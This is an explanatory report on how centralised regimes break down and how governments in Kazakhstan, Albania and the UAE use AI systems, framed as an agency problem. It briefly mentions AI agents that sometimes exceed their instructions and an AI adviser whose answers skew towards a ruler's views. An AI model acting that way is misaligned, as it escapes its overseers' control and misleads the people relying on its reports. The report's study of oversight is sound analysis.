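# The stability of highly centralised regimes and the use of AI in running the state

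## What counts as a centralised regime and as its failure

A centralised regime is one in which a single person or a very small group takes the main decisions of state and no other body can block them. Many monarchies, military juntas and one-man dictatorships have governed this way. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) puts the share of the world's nations ruled by dictatorships at roughly 40 percent, but only some of these are centralised in this sense, and only some changes at the top amount to a failure of the regime. Centralised regimes have similar weaknesses across countries and periods: the ruler hears flattery and false reports, able people leave or lose their posts, subordinates pursue their own ends, and nobody can hand over power safely. Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) in administration, which might relieve some of these weaknesses and worsen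 others.

### Regimes and leaders

In political science, a regime can outlast its ruler, although newspapers tend to name it after him. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime by the basic rules that determine which group its leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leaders and policy. Informal rules count as much as written ones, since many autocracies keep a parliament and hold elections that decide nothing. Geddes, Wright and Frantz call the few people who actually make the most important decisions the leadership group. A regime is this group together with the rules it uses to choose leaders and policies. The leader is whoever holds the top position in the group, whatever the title, and he needs the group's support to stay there.

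A regime can survive the loss of its leader, as Egypt's did in 1981. After Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, an officer and party official from Sadat's inner circle, took his place, and the same people went on governing by the same rules. Iran's regime fell with its leader in 1979, when protests drove out the Shah and a clerical elite took over. The new rulers arrested most of the Shah's senior men who were still in the country.

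### Centralisation, autocracy and state capacity

A regime is more centralised when fewer people inside the government have to agree to a decision. This is different from autocracy, which depends on how rulers come to power and whether voters can remove them. A one-party state whose politburo can overrule or dismiss the party leader is fully autocratic but only moderately centralised. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) give the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao as examples of "hard" autocracies with relatively strong institutions. They also cite Turkey under Erdoğan and Venezuela under Chávez, which kept some democratic features while power became concentrated among very few people.

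Personalist rule is the most extreme form of centralisation. The leader holds power personally, and no party, army or royal house can constrain him. Geddes and colleagues apply the term to autocracies in which one man, military or civilian, has discretion over both policy and personnel. They reserve "military regime" for cases in which other officers can constrain the leader. Idi Amin of Uganda was a general, but they class his rule as personalist because he shut most of the army out of decisions. A junta of three generals who answer to nobody would be centralised without being personalist.

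These distinctions are easier to define than to measure. Blattman and colleagues compared six measures of personalism across autocracies and found correlations between 0.12 and 0.46, most of them around 0.2. Measures of autocracy itself correlate much more strongly, at 0.73 to 0.92. All six personalism measures classify Pinochet's Chile as personalist, with small differences over dates, but they differ on China under Mao and on Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs. A finding about "personalist regimes" can therefore depend a good deal on which list of regimes a researcher used.

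State capacity is a government's ability to collect taxes, keep records and carry out its decisions, and it is separate from centralisation. A ruler whom nobody can block may still run a state that barely functions outside the capital. Blattman and colleagues find that whether centralisation goes together with weak capacity depends on the measure used. When they identify personalist regimes by counting the bodies able to veto policy, those regimes have lower tax revenue and lower state capacity than other autocracies. The difference in capacity almost disappears when they instead use an index of how far the leader has consolidated power. The distinction between capacity and centralisation matters for AI because a tool that helps a ministry process its files adds to capacity without necessarily changing who decides.

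### Breakdown and hazard

Breakdown means the end of a regime, not just the replacement of its leader. Geddes and colleagues count any of three events as breakdown: an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office; force removes the government and a group with different rules replaces it; or the ruling group changes the rules so much that leaders or policymakers come from a different group. A regime survives a coup in which one general replaces another from the same inner circle, but it ends if the coup also replaces the circle, for instance with officers from a different ethnic group.

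Their data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million inhabitants. QoG's *Regime Failure*, an entry in the catalogue of the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, lists the nine kinds of ending that they record:

- insiders change the rules of the regime;
- the incumbent loses an election;
- no incumbent runs, and an opponent wins;
- a popular uprising;
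- a military coup;
- an insurgency, revolution or civil war;
- a foreign invasion or imposition;
- a new autocratic leader takes over, changes the rules and stays in power;
- the state ceases to exist, or the government loses most of its territory.

The hazard is the chance that a regime still standing at the start of a year breaks down in that year. A stable regime has a low hazard. If the hazard *h* is constant, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. About one regime in four lasts ten years at a hazard of 13 percent, compared with about four in five at 2 percent. Real hazards change with wars, slumps and the age of the regime. Nobody can observe the hazard of a single government, so researchers estimate it from how often similar regimes have fallen.

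### Why the definition changes the answer

Before these data existed, scholars often used substitute measures, such as changes of leader, to estimate how long autocracies last. But only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime. The average leader lasted about seven years before removal, half as long as the average regime, so counting changes of leader understates the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent.

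Other studies counted only transitions to democracy as regime failures. But more than half of all breakdowns led to another autocracy, so this method treats the old regime and its successor as one and overstates how long regimes survive. The manuscript version of Geddes, Wright and Frantz's article *New Data Set* gives a median duration of 14 years for a regime and twice that, 28 years, for an unbroken stretch of autocracy as measured by the widely used Polity scores.

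*Democracy and Development*, by Adam Przeworski and his co-authors, concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. But Geddes and colleagues point out that its data recorded a dictatorship's end only when democracy followed, so the book showed only that crises do not make democratisation more likely. This method omits other breakdowns, disproportionately those of military and personalist regimes in poorer countries, and so makes centralised rule look more stable than it is.

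Failure rates are meaningful only when compared with rates from the same data and a comparable period. Even scholars who share the basic definition of a regime count different numbers of regimes, because they disagree about when one ends and another begins. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, treat smaller changes of rule as the end of a regime and count short transitional governments separately. In the country-years that both data sets cover, they find 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues find 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes. Breakdown rates also vary by period in their longer series, which starts in 1789. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1 to 5 percent of existing regimes broke down in a given year, compared with about 20 percent in the revolutionary year of 1848.

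### How long each kind of regime lasts

Geddes first sorted dictatorships into personalist, military and single-party types in 1999, leaving out monarchies and regimes that lasted less than three years. The later data include both. Military regimes have the highest failure rate, about 13 percent a year. Monarchies fail at a rate of about 2 percent a year, though the sample is small, with twelve falling during the period and seven still in power at its end. Geddes and colleagues report a median life of 8 years for military and personalist regimes taken together. Party regimes and monarchies last much longer, about as long as a typical unbroken stretch of autocracy, for which the median is 23 years when regimes are classified only as democracies or dictatorships.

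In personalist regimes, leaders fall at a yearly rate close to that of the regimes themselves, so the two usually fall together. In party regimes, leaders change much more often than the regime ends. Coercion, such as a coup, an uprising or an invasion, ended more than 80 percent of the personalist regimes that broke down and more than 60 percent of the party regimes that did. Military regimes more often ended through elections or changes of rule that insiders made.

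More centralised regimes do not consistently fall sooner. Military regimes, where other officers can restrain the leader, fail at the highest rate, while monarchies, some of them extremely centralised, are very durable. Rule by one man without a strong party or a royal family behind him does tend to be short, but this comparison does not account for other differences between countries. Djuve and colleagues find that low income and weak growth predict breakdown, and part of the gap between personalist and party regimes may reflect the countries in which each arises. The categories are also coarse. Egypt and Tunisia before 2011 count as party regimes, although both were close to the boundary with personalist regimes because their presidents had taken so many decisions into their own hands.

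### What stability is not

Long tenure is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. If a hundred regimes each faced a constant hazard of 13 percent a year, about six would still stand after twenty years. Those six would look exceptionally well governed, although they had survived only by luck. Because tenure reflects only past survival, a regime that has stood for decades can still be in serious danger of failing in the coming year.

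A stable regime does not necessarily govern well; it can impoverish its people and still last for decades. In Blattman and colleagues' raw figures for 1961 to 2010, personalist autocracies grew by an average of 1.37 percent a year, against 2.31 percent for other autocracies and 2.4 percent for democracies. In their regressions, the growth penalty for personalist rule appears with some measures of personalism but not with others. Slow growth may well raise the hazard of breakdown, but it is not part of the definition of breakdown.

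Unrest is also distinct from regime failure. The Political Instability Task Force's *Problem Set Codebook* (2016), which sets out the rules for a catalogue of state failures, has one category for adverse regime changes and others for revolutionary wars, ethnic wars and mass killings. Syria shows why the distinction matters. In their manuscript, Geddes and colleagues described the Syrian dictatorship as "falling as we write", but it survived years of civil war and fell only in December 2024.

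### Two hard cases

A regime can survive its founder. Ruhollah Khomeini led the Islamic Republic of Iran from the revolution until his death in 1989, and Ali Khamenei succeeded him. The rules about who could rise to the top and who had influence stayed the same, so Geddes and colleagues count a single regime from 1979 to the end of their data in 2010. Personalist regimes survive their founders less often, but it happened in Haiti, where power passed from one Duvalier to the next.

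A leader can also survive a change of regime. Benito Mussolini became prime minister of Italy in October 1922 under the existing constitution. In November 1923 a new electoral law gave an absolute majority of seats to the party with the most votes, even if it won only a quarter of the total. Djuve and colleagues treat the passing of that law as the end of one short regime and the start of the Fascist regime, both led by Mussolini.

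Iran in 1953 is more contentious. Djuve and colleagues hold that the coup against the elected prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, ended one regime and began another, although the Shah reigned before and after it. Geddes and colleagues count one monarchy from 1925 to 1979 because, they argue, the Shah could always choose governments and open or close the political system at will. The two groups disagree about whether anyone could block the Shah before the coup, which is a question of fact that the definition cannot settle. Removing Mosaddeq took a coup, which suggests that someone could block the Shah for a time.

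The Italian case implies that a party regime can break down while its leader remains in office. This would happen if a leader used AI to automate so much of the administration that he no longer needed the party, and then took away its say in policy and in the choice of his successor.

### Four mechanisms of failure

When people fear that a ruler will punish them for bringing bad news, they flatter or mislead him and bring him less of it. The more they fear him, the less he can learn about what they think and do. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

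Loss of expertise starts with a ruler's worry about the people he appoints. A capable general or minister is useful but also better able to organise a coup, so the ruler may prefer someone less capable and safer. Over time, skilled people leave or learn to hide their skill.

Subordinates with their own aims are a problem for anyone who has to delegate. Tax collectors, governors and officers know more about their work than the ruler does, and can use that knowledge to keep revenue for themselves, ignore orders or even remove him.

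Succession is dangerous because an heir with enough power to take over later may be able to take over now. Stepping down is also risky. Geddes and colleagues find that 69 percent of personalist leaders who lost power went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed, compared with 37 percent in party regimes.

AI use delays failure by one of these mechanisms if it lowers the yearly chance of breakdown from that cause, and hastens it if it raises that chance. Suppose false reporting alone brought down two regimes in a hundred each year. An AI system that cut the figure to one would delay that kind of failure, whatever its effect on the other three. How the separate effects combine is a further question. A mechanism may also change form while the risk from it stays the same. For example, a ruler whose officials used to tell him what he wanted to hear might instead consult an AI model whose answers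 are just as skewed towards his views.

The data on regime breakdown do not record these hazards separately. Geddes and colleagues record how a regime ended, but a coup may result from a ruler's ignorance, an incompetent army command, a disloyal general or a quarrel over the succession. Evidence about any single mechanism has to come from closer studies of how rulers, officials and, more recently, AI systems behave.

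## What governments now let AI systems do

An AI system that drafts a memo for a minister affects a regime differently from one that renews licences without any official reviewing them. The minister can discard the memo, but a faulty renewal may go unnoticed until somebody complains. How far officials have handed over a task depends on who sets the goal, who can refuse, who can check the result and who can switch the system off.

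### Three levels of use

In advisory use, an AI system informs a decision that a person makes. In automated administration, it prepares or makes routine decisions under human authority, and officials review only some cases. In replacement, it does the work instead of officials.

| Level | Who sets the goal | Who can refuse | Who can check the result | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
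| Advisory use | The official who asks | The same official, before anything happens | The same official, given time and knowledge | The office, at little cost |
| Automated administration | The ministry that writes the rules | An official, usually in exceptional cases or after a complaint | Staff who sample cases, and courts where they are open to citizens | The ministry, while it keeps people who know the work |
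| Replacement of officials | The ruler or minister at the top | Nobody below the top | Only people outside the process | The top, but the service then stops |

The levels apply to tasks, so one ministry can use all three at once. A citizen who receives a licence by phone may not be able to tell automated administration from replacement. The difference is whether the government still employs people who could issue the licence by hand, which is hard to observe from outside. In a centralised regime, an official's power to refuse also matters because he is one of the few people who can obstruct an unlawful order, even though he may be slow or corrupt.

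### Titles and real authority

Some governments have given AI systems a seat, a vote or ministerial rank, but these are formal titles. An AI system has real authority only if its output changes what the state does when nobody intervenes. One way to test this is to consider what would have happened if the output had been the opposite. For example, if a system recommends a firm for a contract and the firm would have won it anyway, the system did not decide who won. By this test, a program with no title that picks tax returns for audit can have more authority than an AI "minister".

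Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state fund, owns stakes in the national oil company and the operator of the power grid. In October 2025 it gave SKAI, its in-house AI system, a seat and a vote on its board of directors. By early January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six meetings, each covering three to seven questions, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына* (2026). SKAI produced an opinion on every question and voted accordingly, almost always in favour, as the other directors did. Its vote made no difference when everyone agreed. Its opinions may have swayed some of the human directors, but the votes alone cannot show that.

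The fund calls SKAI an independent member of the board, but the state owns both the fund and SKAI, which runs on the fund's own servers and uses a language model belonging to Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence. The financial regulator also told an association of minority shareholders that only a natural person may sit on a company's board, as TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported in January 2026. This rule applies to state-owned companies too.

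The fund also has larger plans for AI outside the boardroom. It wants AI to take part in 70 percent of management decisions within two years, according to Profit.kz's *Қазақстанда ЖИ-шешімдерді өндірістік процестерге белсенді енгізуде*, though "taking part" could mean as little as summarising the papers. A more concrete result comes from an AI module that manages water injection in oil fields. It yielded an extra 12,000 tonnes of oil in 2025, worth 1.5 billion tenge, by the fund's own figures in Zakon.kz's *ИИ принесет 700 млрд тенге дохода фонду "Самрук-Қазына*. The fund expects the wider oil-field project to earn about 326 billion tenge by 2030, so nearly all of the benefit is still a forecast. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reported on 1 December that the fund had a new head and that President Tokayev was calling for major reform.

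In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama of Albania, an electoral democracy, announced that an AI system called Diella would join the cabinet and award all public tenders. Diella had until then been a virtual assistant on the state's e-Albania website. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free of corruption", but his government disclosed no details of human oversight, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*.

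A year later, Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reported that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, the project was still in development and no person was legally responsible for it. An expert in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) considered Diella a standard electronic service with a face and a name. The state agency that built Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders. The contracts for Diella are not among the suspect ones, and no one had been convicted when 24 Ore's *OCCRP* (2026) summarised the case.

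Diella is in use, but its role is more limited than the one Rama announced, which was to award every tender. According to the government, its newest version handled about 20,000 exchanges a day by November 2026 and helped citizens obtain official documents. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a video in which Diella introduces a new model of centralised procurement. Its stated task there is to contribute to procurement reform.

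Outsiders have challenged both systems. The Albanian actress Anila Bisha sued over the use of her face and voice for Diella (Ta Nea, *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό*, 2026). The court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case proceed. In Kazakhstan, minority shareholders brought the challenge, and they could rely on a law and a regulator willing to answer them.

### Advice and automation in the United Arab Emirates

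The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation whose hereditary rulers appoint the government, has the broadest programme of the three countries. In June 2025 the prime minister, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the cabinet and of every federal board from January 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government* says the system is meant to support decisions and does not mention giving it a vote.

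In September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved a further system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Its 32 specialised AI advisors assess the likely effects of policies and laws and recommend what to do, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. This use is advisory because ministers still take the decisions, but a minister whose staff cannot redo the analysis has only a weak power to refuse the advice. The same meeting also approved an AI-supported system for issuing cabinet decisions. It is unclear from the government's description whether "issuing" means preparing and circulating a text that ministers have already agreed, or something closer to deciding.

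The UAE also uses AI in making laws. In April 2025 it approved an AI-based regulatory system with the aim of speeding up law-making by as much as 70 percent, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*. A year later the prime minister gave the ministerial council that reviews draft legislation for the cabinet the job of supervising the spread of AI through the federal government, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*. The same council is therefore responsible for both scrutinising laws and promoting the technology that helps to write them.

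The most ambitious target is for ordinary administration. In April 2026 the government announced that half of its sectors and services would use agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal instead of only answering questions. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister promising "autonomous execution and decision-making". The first four federal agents, which the government launched in May, were more modest. *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, describes them as helping staff with procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support.

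Some local services go further and count as automated administration. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences without waiting for the holder to apply. In July, Ajman, one of the smaller emirates, announced the country's first trade licence renewal by agentic AI. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) distinguishes services that already complete transactions from those still in development, and describes official guidance that requires agents to get the customer's consent before acting.

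TAMM processes 95 percent of requests "using AI", which could mean that AI sorts the requests or that it decides them. Dubai's electricity and water authority reports that it made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in under 90 days, but 13 of the 16 rely on a single framework for reconciling payments.

In November 2026 the UAE cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI and set March 2027 as the launch date for Mira, an agent that will give people access to all federal services. The wording of the target had changed by then. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), half of government operations are to move to models "supported by" agentic AI, a target that might be met by giving clerks an AI assistant. The strategy also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government work by 90 percent, but that figure means little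 without a definition of quality.

Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who runs the programme, says agentic AI "does not replace people", in Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. The government plans to train 80,000 federal employees to use it. But an office can keep all its staff and still reach the third level for a given task if nobody there does that task any more.

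### AI in administration as an agency problem

Al Gergawi has also compared an AI agent to an extra team member who carries out tasks "exactly the way you want them done", in WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). An AI agent that always did this would remove the agency problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf, and knows more than you, to pursue your aims. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that giving tasks to AI is a new version of the same problem. They argue that six assumptions of the standard model, in which a "principal" delegates work to an "agent", each apply to AI in government.

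Two of the six conditions apply fairly easily. One is that the agent's actions matter to the principal, as they plainly do when an AI system reviews tax returns or flags welfare fraud. The other is that the principal cannot watch the agent at work. Software is often harder to monitor than a clerk, because even trained administrators struggle to audit systems built on deep learning.

Three other assumptions of the model hold only in part. The first is that a single principal sets the terms of delegation. A centralised regime has one at the top, but ministers, agencies and suppliers stand between him and the software. The second is that both sides know the rules and the agent acts rationally within them. Developers may know what goal they gave a system but be unable to predict its behaviour in an unfamiliar case. The third is that the principal can dictate terms, which is harder for a government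 that depends on an outside supplier or no longer has staff who could take the work back.

Self-interest is the assumption that fits worst. An official may shirk because effort costs him something, or cheat because it pays. Software has no such motive. Wuttke and colleagues put technical faults in its place, such as biased training data and badly defined objectives, and AI agents also sometimes exceed their instructions. The results may look much like shirking, but the remedies are different. Suppose an official would gain *b* by cheating, faces a chance *p* of getting caught and would then suffer a penalty *F*. In the simplest version of the model, cheating does not pay if

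*pF* > *b*.

A ruler who seldom catches offending officials can compensate with harsher punishment. If the chance of detection falls from one in two to one in ten, a penalty five times as heavy deters just as well. Good wages and the hope of promotion also help, because they give the official more to lose. An AI system has no salary, career or fear of prison, so *F* has no counterpart. People have to find and correct its faults, and harsher punishment cannot make up for poor inspection.

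Rama treats the absence of these motives as an advantage. He told the *New York Times*, in a remark that Ta Nea quotes, that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and does not fear reprisals. This is a fair point about the software, since a program that awards contracts has no relatives to favour. But the people who build it, choose its inputs and report on its performance still have friends and careers, as the investigation of Diella's developers suggests. The UAE's 32 cabinet advisors draw their recommendations from an approved set of sources, so whoever approves that set has some influence over all the advisors.

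The UAE also assesses its ministers on how well and how fast they adopt AI, which gives them a strong personal interest in its reported success. Under the rules in Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, each minister heads the team that sets the ministry's targets and the indicators for judging the change. A minister who wants a good assessment can therefore choose measures that are easy to meet.

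AI may therefore move the agency problem from many clerks to a few specialists, suppliers and ministers. A ruler might well find this smaller group easier to watch and punish, but each member controls more, and the specialists know far more about the system than he does. Wuttke and colleagues draw on research into a "competence-control dilemma", in which an agent becomes harder to monitor or overrule the more its expertise exceeds the principal's. It is unclear which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on whether the ruler has engineers of his own or buys the system from abroad.

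Wuttke and colleagues also tested citizens' reactions in a UK survey experiment, in which respondents read about tax, welfare and bail services, some with human staff in charge and some with AI. Reading about AI's efficiency raised respondents' trust in government but lowered their sense of control. Both fell sharply when respondents read that nobody could understand the system's decisions, challenge them or reverse the handover. The respondents were Britons reading about imagined services. People under an autocracy may care just as much about losing control, but they had less of it to begin with and cannot vote the government out.

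### Few independent checks

Independent evaluations of these systems are rare, and most of the figures come from the governments that run them. Official figures mainly cover usage and satisfaction, such as the 92 percent satisfaction the UAE reports for its priority digital services. Satisfaction is useful to know, but a citizen who receives a licence in two minutes cannot tell whether the system wrongly refused someone else.

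Outside research has concentrated on policing and surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) used audits, procurement notices and press investigations to compare six state AI systems in six countries, including a policing platform in China. It found that human oversight can exist on paper but fail in practice because users do not comply with it. Centralised systems under executive control, particularly in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight altogether. The systems were chosen for their use in surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, so the findings cannot show how often oversight fails in a licensing office, but they are a reason to doubt that requiring human review is enough.

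The UAE and Kazakhstan are also an uncertain guide to larger states. Both have small populations compared with China's, where a ruling party has to direct officials across a vast territory and both the gains from automation and the harm from a mistake could be much greater. A government could show which level of use it had reached by publishing how often officials overrule an AI system and how many of them can still do the work without it.

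## False reports from below and what AI can learn from them

Rulers relied on figures from the officials they were judging long before ministries began to report on their own AI systems. A governor who misses a production target can admit it and risk his post, or he can claim to have met it. If no newspaper, court or rival party can check the claim, lying is often safer. The ruler may well suspect some of his governors are lying, but he cannot easily tell which ones.

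Officials who fear punishment may hide bad news from their ruler, which is one form of Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma. The ruler could promise not to punish anyone who brings bad news, but in a centralised regime nobody can hold him to that promise, so a cautious official will still keep quiet.

Ordinary citizens also hide their views. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view one does not hold, out of fear or for gain. For example, a clerk who dislikes the leader may cheer him at a rally because colleagues are watching or because he hopes to be promoted. People who censor themselves stay silent rather than lie, but this leaves the ruler just as ignorant of what they think.

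### Inflated reports and hidden opinions

Officials mostly misreport things that somebody else could measure. If a governor reports a harvest that never happened, an inspector can discover the lie by weighing the grain in the warehouse. Opinions that people hide can't be checked this way. Even accurate footage of a cheering crowd doesn't show a ruler whether people meant it.

Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, notes that rulers need credible information about the elite's intentions to manage threats from the elite, and information about public grievances to manage threats from below. Distortions by residents and officials can also reinforce each other. A district official may report that residents are content because that is what they told him, and he has good reasons not to question them further.

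China's Great Leap Forward is the best-known case of inflated reports. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958 and later revised the figure to 200 million. Local officials had competed to report record yields, and the state then took grain from villages based on those inflated figures, which contributed to the famine that followed.

Officials can also mislead their superiors by leaving things out. In *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen compared a Chinese monitoring agency's internal communications with higher authorities to complaints that citizens had posted publicly online. The agency tended to omit complaints about corruption when they implicated lower officials or people tied to them by patronage, but it seldom altered the complaints it passed on.

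*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Luis Martínez, 2022) compares official growth figures with satellite measurements of how bright countries are at night. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in more authoritarian countries, and Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 percent. At that rate, a country that grew by 4 percent would report 5.4 percent. His method cannot show whether rulers believed these figures or only wanted foreigners to believe them.

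### How false reports accumulate

A single false report may do little harm, but the official who made it has to defend it the following year. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2024) models this mathematically. The ruler sets a target, such as a harvest, and *v* is the true result minus the target, so a shortfall makes *v* negative. Advisers distort the report by an amount *e*, so the ruler sees *v* − *e* instead of *v*. If the harvest is 10 million tonnes short and the advisers hide 9 million, then *v* = −10, *e* = −9 and the ruler sees a shortfall of only 1 million tonnes.

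Two equations describe how these quantities change over time:

d*v* = *α*(−*v* + *e*) d*t* + *σ* d*W*

d*e* = −*k g*(*e*, *v*) d*t*

In the equation for *v*, the ruler corrects only the part of the problem he can see, at speed *α*, while the term *σ* d*W* adds random shocks such as bad weather. In the equation for *e*, the constant *k* sets how fast advisers' lies grow. The function *g* is never negative, so advisers never take back a lie. Putkaradze argues that an adviser who suddenly told the truth would have to explain why things seemed to have got worse overnight.

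While the lies are small, *g* is roughly the size of *v*, so advisers add to them faster when the shortfall is larger. Without the random shocks, a shortfall then follows d*v*/d*t* = *α*(*e* − *v*) and d*e*/d*t* = *kv*. Solutions that grow or shrink at a constant rate *λ* must satisfy

*λ*² + *αλ* − *αk* = 0.

The product of the two roots, −*αk*, is negative, so one root is always positive. The shortfall and the lie therefore grow together however small *k* is. With Putkaradze's values, *α* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.05 per month, the positive root is about 0.046, so the shortfall and the lie both double roughly every 15 months at first. Growth slows later because advisers have to be more careful once the lie is large.

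In the simulations, the gap between a new ruler's target and the result shrinks about tenfold in the first year, before the lies have built up, and then grows to several times its original size within about twelve years. The ruler notices little of this because *v* − *e* stays small. Making officials carry out orders ten times faster only halves the eventual gap. Consulting ten advisers also helps little, because their average distortion still grows with the true shortfall.

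These results depend on the assumption that lies never shrink. When Putkaradze allowed advisers to cut back their lies while the true shortfall was small, some simulated regimes stayed stable for 40 years, although several shocks in quick succession could still destabilise them. His value for *k* is also a rough guess, based on how often democracies change their leaders rather than on measurements of how fast officials become dishonest.

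Putkaradze compares the model with Soviet grain statistics for 1928 to 1940, a period that includes the famine of 1932–33. His figures imply a gap of very roughly 10 million tonnes between official harvest figures and Western estimates, on harvests of about 65 million tonnes. Stalin may have been deceived too. A historical study that Putkaradze cites argues from Stalin's writings of 1932 and 1933 that he did not know the true numbers.

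The model's match to these data is weak evidence for the model. Putkaradze fitted its remaining parameters to the same series, so the match cannot show that the model predicts anything. He also treats the official figure, which is itself the false report, as the target. This makes the shortfall equal to the size of the lie, so the data cannot show whether one drove the other.

The equations can help in thinking about AI, although Putkaradze does not use them for that. Suppose the ruler had an accurate sensor that his advisers could not tamper with, such as a satellite that measures crops. If he relied on it completely, *e* would drop out of the equations and his corrections would work. If he gave it the same weight as his advisers' reports, the lie would still grow, at about half the speed, unless the disagreement between the two made him suspicious. An AI system that only increases how fast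 orders are carried out raises *α*, which helps much less than such a sensor would.

### The argument that AI removes the handicap

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn this weakness of dictatorships into a strength. The desire to concentrate information and power in one place was their main handicap in the twentieth century, but it "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century", in the words that Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, quotes from him. The argument has roughly these steps:

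1. Cameras, phones and electronic payments record what people do, without an official having to write a report.
2. These records reveal what people want and what they are likely to do.
3. Machines can process all of them in one place, which no planning office could do with paper.
4. A government that collects everything will therefore understand its country better than one whose information is scattered.

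The third step is the easiest to accept, at least as far as the volume of content goes. China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, far too many for human censors to read. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026) describes how platforms such as WeChat and Weibo turned to AI for this reason. In September 2025 a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. One user reported that a WeChat message joking about immortality vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague he had sent it to.

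*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues, in Farrell's later summary, that officials will manipulate any data that affect their careers, and that machine learning cannot solve this political problem. Farrell, Newman and Wallace also expect biased systems to do more harm in autocracies than in democracies. If police are sent to a district because of a model's prediction, they will record more offences there, and those records will seem to confirm the prediction. In a democracy, journalists or courts may eventually notice the error. Farrell concedes that the article made "plausibility claims" without testing them.

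*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how officials' incentives can distort the data in either direction. Local authorities may suppress alerts or report fewer incidents when the leadership demands stability, and may exaggerate threats to look loyal and busy when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have an incentive to overstate how well their products work.

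Officials can tamper with a system meant to run without their judgement. During the pandemic, China's health codes gave each person a green, yellow or red status that determined where they could go. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anyone in Beijing who trusted those codes would have mistaken a bank run for an outbreak of disease.

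### What repression does to training data

The second step, from records to what people want, is open to a different objection, which is that people change what they say when they know someone is watching. In 2023 Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, tested how this affects AI. He scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, with a model that a Chinese social media company used. Farrell, who describes the experiment, does not know how Yang obtained the model.

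Yang found that AI became less accurate at censorship the more censorship and repression there had already been. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) adds that accuracy fell further during crises, when people speak more openly. An AI model learns to recognise dissent from examples, and frightened people provide few. When they suddenly speak openly, their language differs from the training data.

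More data of the same kind brought negligible improvement. Chinese-language Twitter posts, which the Chinese state could not delete, helped much more. Yang therefore concluded that free countries help autocracies to censor. The findings are the same in the abstract of a later version of the paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, but neither abstract includes accuracy figures that would show how large the effects are.

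Law points out, however, that in simulations foreign data do not fully make up for the bias, and that people on Weibo use puns, homophones and local references that seldom appear on Western platforms. The two accounts are compatible, since a model can improve a good deal and still miss much of what Chinese users say.

Yang's experiment measured how well a model recognises sensitive posts, not how well a ruler understands public opinion. The two are related, because a ruler who cannot recognise dissent will probably underestimate it. But rulers also keep informers and, as Farrell notes, commission secret opinion polls and run petition systems. A reader who commented on Farrell's essay objected that the Chinese regime has survived since 1949 without especially good data on what people think, helped by a cohesive elite and close ties between party and army. Ignorance of public opinion may add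 to the risks a regime faces but not be enough to bring down one that is strong in other ways.

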